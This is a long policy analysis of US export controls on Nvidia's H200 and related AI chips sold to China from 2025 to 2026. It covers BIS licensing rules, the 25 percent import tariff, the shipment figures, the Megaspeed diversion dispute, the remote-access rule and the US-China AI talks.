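The day before he met Xi, Trump called Nvidia's Blackwell chip "super-duper" and said he might discuss it with Xi. The remark probably helped Nvidia become the first company worth $5 trillion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Nvidia had been developing the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip for China that would still be more powerful than the H20.

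After the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips in general and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying some. "We're not talking about the Blackwell," he said. He had told Xi that purchases were a matter between China and Nvidia, with the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee", although the US government decides whether each sale may happen. The official Chinese account did not mention chips, but it reported that Xi spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI.

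According to current and former officials cited in *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia's push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025), Jensen Huang had asked Trump to allow Blackwell sales, and Trump wanted to discuss the request with Xi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who helped lead the trade talks, also opposed the sales. With almost all of his top advisers opposed, Trump dropped the subject.

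The officials had some motive to tell reporters they had won the argument, but their account fits Trump's public change of tone and Lutnick's remarks in July about keeping Nvidia's best chips from China. This evidence suggests that a concession worth tens of billions of dollars in sales nearly became part of the summit talks because a chief executive had asked for it, and that the president's advisers kept it out when no rule or statute would have.

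Beijing was not pressing hard in public for Nvidia's products. Huang said that week that he had not applied for licences to sell his newest chips in China because Chinese officials had made clear they did not want Nvidia there. He said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent in 2022 to close to zero by October 2025. Two people familiar with the Chinese market told reporters that Beijing did not want to settle for the H20 because it expected domestic chips to catch up soon. One of them thought Chinese buyers would still consider the B30A.

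### The December announcement

The H200 gave Trump a middle option. It was far better than the chip Chinese officials were rejecting, but a generation behind the one his advisers had fought over. By November 21, American officials were in early discussions about selling it to China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Three days later, Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers", understood Xi "the best", and would make the decision himself.

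On December 8 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent cut for the US government. He said that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively. Neither government had mentioned these chips in its published account of Busan, and the administration named nothing that China would do in exchange. The decision was therefore less closely tied to the truce than the affiliates rule was. It may have been a gesture to keep relations warm before the 2026 summits, a success for Huang's lobbying, or both.

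The administration justified the sales mainly on economic grounds. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia had made the same argument for selling the H20, a much weaker chip, saying that sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

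The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so it is far better for training a large model or serving many users at once, but only slightly better for answering a single user. Trump had defended the H20 sales by calling that chip obsolete, a description that did not fit the H200, whose TPP is more than three times the 2023 export-control threshold.

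The warning that Matt Pottinger and other former officials gave about the H20 in July applies more strongly to the H200, which would ease China's shortage of computing power for training as well as inference. Rubio's warning about Chinese data centres also applies, though less strongly than it did to Blackwell. An H200 has about 44 percent of a B200's TPP and 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, so a Chinese company with enough electricity and money could make up much of the difference by buying two or three times as many.

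### How sales would change the American lead

Suppose the United States adds A units of computing power in a year, and China adds C units from its own factories and all other sources except American exports. The American lead in new computing power is the ratio A ÷ C. If American companies also export X units to China, the lead falls to A ÷ (C + X). Because C is small, the lead is very sensitive to exports.

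Setting A at 100 shows how much depends on C. The figures in this table are illustrations of the arithmetic, not forecasts:

| Computing power exported to China (X) | American lead if China otherwise adds 5 | American lead if China otherwise adds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 times | 5 times |
| 5 | 10 times | 4 times |
| 10 | 6.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 20 | 4 times | 2.5 times |

Exports equal to a tenth of what America installs cut the American lead by two thirds if Huawei and other Chinese firms can make very few chips. If they can make many, the lead is smaller to begin with, and the same exports cut it by one third. The damage from H200 sales therefore depends on the long-disputed question of how quickly Huawei could replace American chips. Those who think Huawei is far behind should expect the most damage, while those who think it is catching up should expect less and should also doubt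 how much dependence the sales can create.

The table assumes that exports do not reduce American supply. If each chip for China came out of an American order, the lead would be (A − X) ÷ (C + X). With exports of 10 and Chinese supply of 5, the lead would be 6 times instead of 6.7, so displacement would reduce it much less than the addition to China's supply does.

TPP also somewhat overstates the H200's performance relative to Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips can process 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones, and the H200 has no such mode. The TPP formula multiplies speed by bit length, so the score doesn't reflect this gain, but a developer who can run a model at 4 bits benefits from it. An estimate based on 4-bit arithmetic would show a larger American lead, with or without the sales.

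It remained unclear how many chips China would buy. A million H200s have a total processing performance (TPP) of 15.8 billion, about the same as 440,000 B200s. Beijing could keep the number near zero by continuing to discourage purchases, and Washington could limit it through licences. BIS set an upper limit in January.

### The January 2026 rule

The rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It moved eligible applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so an exporter who meets every condition can still be refused. The presumption of denial still applies if the exporter neither supplies the required certification nor commits to supplying it before shipment.

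To meet the performance limits, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so designers cannot get under the bandwidth limit by moving memory from one to the other. The exporter must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change to the specifications since the chip first went on sale.

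The easier review covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from other countries stay under a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026), so Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan, have to travel through the United States to qualify. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies that want to install the chips outside China. Such a company could therefore get a licence more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

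**American supply.** The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC was already short of capacity, and it makes Hopper and Blackwell chips with closely related processes. Read literally, this condition could rule out most new H200 production for China and leave only chips that Nvidia had in stock or could make with capacity no American customer wanted. BIS would have to decide how literally to read it, and an outsider could hardly check a claim about what a factory would otherwise have made.

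The total processing performance (TPP) of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American users, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Because past sales count toward the American total, an older, popular chip starts with a high limit, which stops rising as American buyers move to newer chips.

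The cap also kept Nvidia from designing a chip for China alone, as it did with the H20. BIS wrote in its summary that only chips already on sale in the United States would qualify, and because the cap is half of a chip's US sales, a chip with no US sales could not be sold to China at all. But the cap applies to each product separately, so it does not limit China to a fixed share of America's total computing power.

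Exporters must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. They must also confirm that no organisation on the Entity List is a party to the sale. None of these groups may use the chips remotely.

The buyer must describe how it screens its customers and protects the building that houses the chips. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, including those whose ultimate parent company is there.

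A cloud company must also promise not to share model weights trained on the chips with any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This could be the most demanding condition in the rule. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, and the condition, read literally, would forbid that for a model trained on rented H200s. It applies to buyers that rent out computing power and to their customers, but much less clearly to a laboratory training on its own machines.

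An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. It may test a sample it chooses from the batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends the easier review for each exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another.

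Testing can reveal that a chip is faster than declared, but not who will be using it a year later. To track that, BIS relies on statements that Chinese buyers make to American exporters, which it has the right to check by "any methods it deems appropriate". But it has much less power to inspect a data centre in China than a laboratory in California, and Chinese companies would risk trouble at home by giving an American agency a full list of their customers.

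### How the 25 percent became an import tariff

BIS did not mention the 25 percent anywhere in the rule. Trump imposed it through a separate proclamation, which he signed on January 14 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) put a 25 percent duty on two narrow groups of chips from January 15, the day the BIS rule took effect:

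| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip it appears to target |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The bands are so narrow that they exclude Nvidia's H100, which has the same TPP as the H200 but memory too slow to trigger the duty. An exporter could therefore apply to sell H100s to China under the January rule without owing the 25 percent duty.

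The White House then exempted from the tariff chips for large American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and for any other use that the Commerce Secretary finds helpful to the American supply chain. The tariff therefore covers very little besides chips bound for other countries. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* described the targets as chips "not intended for use in the United States".

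An H200 bound for China goes from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to the United States, where its importer pays the duty. A laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, and Nvidia exports the chips under its licence. The National Law Review advised companies to plan for both the duty and the licence conditions.

Importers can normally reclaim most of a duty through a refund called drawback if they later export the goods, but Trump ruled that out for these chips. Companies can often avoid duty by keeping goods in a foreign-trade zone, an area inside the country that customs law treats as outside it for tariff purposes. BIS required the testing to take place in the "customs territory of the United States", which seems to make that difficult.

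The duty differs somewhat from the revenue share that Trump announced because customs officials charge it on the chip's value at import, which may not match the price the Chinese buyer pays. If, hypothetically, Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, the government would collect $5,000, or about 17 percent of the sale price.

The tariff is much easier to defend legally than the 15 percent payment on the H20. The government can cite a published order and Section 232, a statute in which Congress gave the president power over imports, and courts have usually allowed presidents wide discretion under it. The government can also argue that the tariff doesn't violate the ban on licence fees, because customs officials collect the duty from the importer and BIS collects nothing for considering the application.

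The H200 duty could still violate the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The government's best defence of the H20 payment was that chips shipped from Taiwan to China never left an American state. Routing H200s through the United States removed that defence, but it lets the government argue that it taxes the chips when they arrive, not when they leave. A challenger would reply that the exemptions cover nearly every import except those awaiting export, and that the government itself requires the chips to pass through the United States. The Supreme Court struck down the port charge in 1998 even though it was labelled a "user fee", and it could also decide that calling this charge an "import duty" does not save it.

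Section 232 poses another difficulty for the government. The Commerce Department found that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips, but a chip that stops at an American laboratory on its way to China adds little to that dependence. Imports for American data centres do add to it, yet they are exempt. The White House reasoned that it should tax imports that do not help build the domestic supply chain. A court might accept that reasoning, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that requires exporters to bring those same chips into the country.

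Nvidia would have the clearest standing to sue because it bears the cost, but it has the same reason to stay quiet as it had over the H20. The duty also does not address the security objection, since charging 25 percent of a chip's value raises the price for a Chinese laboratory without making the chip less capable.

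## What happened to the licensed H200 chips, January to November 2026

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese companies, about 26 percent of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the figures on November 19, 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Far fewer chips reached mainland China, because each buyer also needed Beijing's permission to import them.

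The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. If all the licensed chips had been H200s, they would have had about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 387,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Officials did not necessarily judge the other 2.5 million chips a security risk. Under the January 2026 rule, a product's shipments to China could not exceed half of its US sales, so Nvidia would have needed to sell almost 7 million chips in the United States to ship 3.4 million to China. Some applications may also have been pending when the period ended.

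### The buyers and the Pentagon's list

Four of the approved buyers appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies:

| Buyer | Chips licensed | Share of all chips licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Total | 272,000 | 30.9% |

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are internet companies that develop AI models, and BYD makes electric cars. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also received approval.

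The list does not itself prohibit exports to these companies. But the January rule required exporters to confirm that the chips were not for military users, and the Defense Department reviews licence applications. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies on the list had received over 30 percent of the chips sent to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage matches the share of chips licensed to these companies, but the committee's records do not show how many they received.

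The timing weakens McGuire's criticism somewhat. Bloomberg Law found that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after the Commerce Department had approved their licences. The news reports did not name these buyers, but Tencent was probably not among them, since the Pentagon had already listed it in January 2025.

Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Nvidia's applications named two much smaller companies, Maginfra and New Matrix. He called them fake companies and suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast did not make clear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved sales to either one, and neither company answered a request for comment.

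According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Because the ratings were all the same, they could not help BIS tell safe buyers from risky ones, so BIS would have had to find any suspicious buyers itself.

### Pressure to approve the licences

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, said the agency seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny".

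The Commerce Department replied that it had followed the January rule and its additional security requirements. BIS also said several agencies took part in the decisions. Nvidia described a process lasting more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Both accounts could be true. The departments are supposed to finish reviewing an application within 90 days, so an official may have had good reason to hurry a slow one. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought an approval rate of about one in four showed that BIS was not approving everything. But that rate is weak evidence of careful review, because exporters may have asked for more than they expected to get. A stronger defence would have to explain why BIS approved particular buyers, and the published totals do not include those reasons.

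### Why few chips reached the mainland

By May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any. As of May 11, the licence records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped".

Kessler told the House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that Washington was licensing more buyers at the time, but that deliveries remained negligible.

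The first sizeable deliveries came that summer. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s within a few weeks, and a few other Chinese companies were expecting similar shipments, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tencent's delivery was about 7 percent of what Washington had licensed for it.

Beijing had begun to approve imports case by case, much as BIS was reviewing exports. It required companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Tencent was licensed for 150,000. Tencent's figure includes subsidiaries, which may explain the difference.

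Most of the chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November, around 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would draw about 420 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

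Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. These companies had asked for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's chips, so James may have overstated the case when he argued that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the market. If the government had let the companies buy freely, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have lost orders. Small import quotas let large companies have some American chips while keeping most of the mainland market for domestic suppliers.

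Protecting domestic chipmakers now looks like a more important motive for Beijing than holding out for a better chip. Beijing might have been holding out when it discouraged purchases of the H20 in 2025, but it then restricted the much better H200 too. Chinese officials may still have been waiting for Blackwell.

### Figures that do not fit together

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 | House committee |
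| H200s held in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 | Reuters |
| H200s delivered to major Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each for several companies | Reuters |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter ending October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia |

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Few H200s had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived later. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales covers most of that later period. Even if all of it came from those chips, Nvidia would have sold them for an average of $4,000 each, far too little for an H200.

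At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to 80,000 to 96,000 chips. That is more than one would expect from "several" deliveries of 10,000, but Nvidia's figure could include chips that customers had bought and were storing in Hong Kong. Nvidia may also have moved chips there without yet recording a sale. If it did not, the 600,000 figure is too high or includes chips that Nvidia did not count as licensed sales to China. The 600,000 figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of its shipments as "limited", because it would be about two thirds of all the chips licensed by May.

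A claim that chips "reached China" could mean that they reached Hong Kong or the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already reached China, even if a company in Shenzhen is still waiting for a permit to import it.

Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, according to Inquisitr. If that share refers to the same quarter, the licensed chips can explain only part of it, because $2.4 billion would be 9.5 percent of only about $25 billion, a level Nvidia's total revenue passed in early 2024. In that case, these customers must also have bought other products, or chips for use elsewhere.

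A 25 percent duty on the full $2.4 billion would have given the American government $600 million, 80 times the $7.5 million that a 15 percent share of Nvidia's H20 sales would have produced in the same quarter of 2025. The actual duty was probably lower, because a chip's import value may be less than its sale price.

Importers owe the duty when chips enter the United States, whether or not anyone in China later takes delivery. If 600,000 H200s took that route with a declared value of $20,000 each, the government would have collected $3 billion. Customs receipts could therefore help settle how many chips Nvidia sent, if the government published them in enough detail.

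### The dispute over Megaspeed

While Beijing was holding back licensed chips, some American officials were more worried about chips that Chinese companies might be getting without a licence. Catalini and Rugaber cite reports in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had bought more than $4 billion of advanced Nvidia chips. The Information estimated that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary had shipped at least $7.5 billion of such chips to China over two years. That would be about three times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter ending in October.

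BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department. The New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped BIS's investigation after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and in November 2026 it said it took its legal obligations seriously.

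Some officials wanted to restrict sales to Megaspeed by adding it to the Entity List. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted because he was concerned it would escalate the trade war with China, according to sources quoted by Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Curi and Caputo also reviewed the Commerce Department's published notices and found that it had not added any company to the list in more than a year. Reuters had reported in June that more than 100 companies identified as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, were still not on the list.

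At Busan, Washington had agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for one year, but neither government had announced an end to new Entity List additions. If officials held back on additions for fear of upsetting Beijing, China gained a concession from the truce that appeared in neither government's account of the deal. Slow administration could also explain the pause, but its length fits the sources' explanation better.

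Caputo and Curi (2026) interviewed six high-level sources and reported in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion three times, in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick and Kessler resisted. At the last meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned that new controls would start a trade war. Other officials replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump told them, "Let's get it done", and Lutnick offered to come back with options.

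The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick that day. On November 13, however, Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months", but "Commerce has the pen". Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, noted that Bessent did not deny the reports of tension with Lutnick. His remarks confirmed the policy dispute, but not the account of the November 5 meeting.

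Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence suspected her of spying for China, according to The New York Times. China denied the spying allegations, and Trump said Huang had told him he had not known she was suspected. The allegations affected policy because Huang had been the leading advocate of chip sales to China and Megaspeed was at the centre of the diversion inquiry.

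Bessent also said that Trump had made it "very clear China should not receive any Nvidia chips above H100s", according to *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026). As stated, that limit would rule out the H200, a stronger chip whose sale Trump himself had announced and which the Commerce Department was licensing. Bessent may have meant chips newer than the Hopper generation, or Trump may have changed his mind.

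### The November 16 rule

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips by renting time on machines in another country. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power in this way, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

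This market had become large. Trump administration officials had asked Oracle, an American cloud company, to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, according to New York Times reporting described in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026). The lease would have given Tencent access to ten times as many chips as the H200s it received in the summer. Kessler told the officials that Lutnick had concerns because cancellation would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

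BIS released its rule on rented chips on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) uses "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term for AI.

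An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies. American export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by not asking questions.

BIS set the threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s or 333 B200s. Even if the chips in Oracle's planned lease were no faster than H200s, their combined TPP would be more than 130 times the threshold.

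BIS counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. A company might still try to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers. That could work for answering users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of a model, but training a large model across such sites would be much harder.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre later starts renting significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence. Owners and operators of data centres that were already doing so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, which is unsurprising given what BIS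 had told companies since 2009.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considered them less of a security threat. ByteDance could benefit greatly from this exemption. Enforcing its limits may be difficult, since chips used for recommender systems can also be used to train language models.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Oracle could receive chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence under the overseas data centre provision to rent significant capacity to Tencent. BIS also threatened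 to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter export controls and Entity List additions.

BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips made abroad are controlled data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The new rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer or its parent company is based in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to design an AI chip at home, have a foreign factory make it and present it as unrestricted.

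BIS also formally rescinded the Biden administration's diffusion rule, 18 months after announcing it would. That removed the export control on the weights of advanced closed models.

BIS will review licence applications for overseas data centres case by case, instead of presuming denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting H200s in Malaysia than of installing its own there, because the January rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned chips outside China. Case-by-case review also gives Washington another possible concession to offer Beijing in talks. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, more than five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences.

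The cabinet dispute helps explain why BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent's side had won the argument over rented chips, and the Commerce Department was publicly crediting its rivals with the policy. But the rule did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List or end case-by-case licensing of H200 sales to China.

### Nvidia stops shipping

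On Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reported.

Nvidia decided to stop these sales while it still had permission to make them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the company was stopping despite earlier American approval, and Nvidia acknowledged that it had received licences. The new restrictions on overseas data centres did not prohibit licensed H200 sales to mainland buyers.

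Beijing's import limits probably explain much of the low sales. If hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, also attributed the low sales to Beijing's failure to authorise imports.

The scandal gave Nvidia another reason to stop, because any new shipment would have drawn attention from Congress and the Treasury while the company was trying to repair its reputation. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). However, Kress did not date the last shipment, so Nvidia may have stopped before Huang resigned.

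As of December 5, 2026, BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the January policy or changed the November rule. Nvidia could resume shipments under licences that are still valid if BIS does not suspend or revoke them and its customers can get import approval. AMD has said it complies with export laws, but it has not announced a similar halt for the MI325X.

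## What Trump and Xi agreed about AI in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, two days after Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. At these meetings they discussed AI itself as well as the chips it runs on. Both governments published some of what they agreed, and the rest is known from remarks by American officials, mainly Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

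### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Before 2026, the closest the United States and China had come to agreeing on a limit on AI was a statement by Joe Biden and Xi in November 2024. Meeting in Lima, Peru, they affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The statement covered one decision about one class of weapon, so there was little room to dispute its meaning. Outsiders could not verify compliance, because satellites cannot show whether a person or a machine gives an order inside a command bunker. The statement also required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine.

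The two governments had held their first official talks on AI in Geneva that May. The talks ended without a joint statement or a specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A second round was never put on the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts in any new talks, to avoid the problem that had stalled the Geneva meeting.

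### Beijing: an agreement to talk

Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026 revived the talks. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), listed 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but did not mention AI, chips or Taiwan.

On May 19, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, which the White House had left out of its account. After Busan, by contrast, the White House had listed promises that Beijing did not confirm. The omission may reflect what each government wanted from the visit. To Vima (2026) described the White House account as a businesslike trade reset and the Chinese one as the opening of a multiyear framework for "strategic stability".

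Bessent told CNBC during the visit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said the two countries would set up a "protocol" of best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting hold of powerful models. On the way home, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

Taken literally, Bessent's protocol would have been a substantial commitment. Anyone, including criminal groups, can download open models, so Beijing would have had to stop some of its own companies from publishing their strongest ones, and American laboratories would have had to guard their weights much more closely against theft. China's list of results from the September summit did not include a protocol. By November, Bessent was talking about an exchange of best practices for testing models.

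Both governments had a recent reason to talk. The American laboratory Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting China's access. In her account, they then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, withhold them and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thought this gave Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, although it also wanted Chinese companies to deploy AI agents quickly.

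What the leaders said about chips is harder to establish. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on May 14 that export controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day, Trump told reporters that the subject "didn't come up", then said in the same conversation that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Given these conflicting answers, outsiders have little hope of reconstructing any unwritten agreement on chips.

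### The boards of trade and investment

The White House called the new Board of Trade and Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the Beijing agreement. The governments plan to use the Board of Trade to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", a category that almost certainly excludes advanced chips. The Board of Investment is a forum for discussing investment between the two countries.

The Board of Investment could have more effect on technology. Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China argued in the DigiChina forum that it would give the Treasury more say over which technologies count as sensitive when Chinese companies want to invest in the United States. Bessent, who will chair the board, had promised that officials would not refer non-sensitive investments to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block or unwind foreign deals. Combs cited batteries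 as a borderline case because Chinese firms make the best ones and American AI data centres could use them.

Both boards have started slowly. The leaders put them into operation in September, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the two sides agreed to recommend better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. But the Chinese commerce ministry called a November 13 video conference the Board of Trade's inaugural meeting, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Chinese list of September results did not mention the Board of Investment by name, though it may have been one of the "other mechanisms" in the item on trade. On November 19, six days after the Board of Trade's first meeting, Trump credited it with bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship",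 though neither government had yet finalised the tariff cuts.

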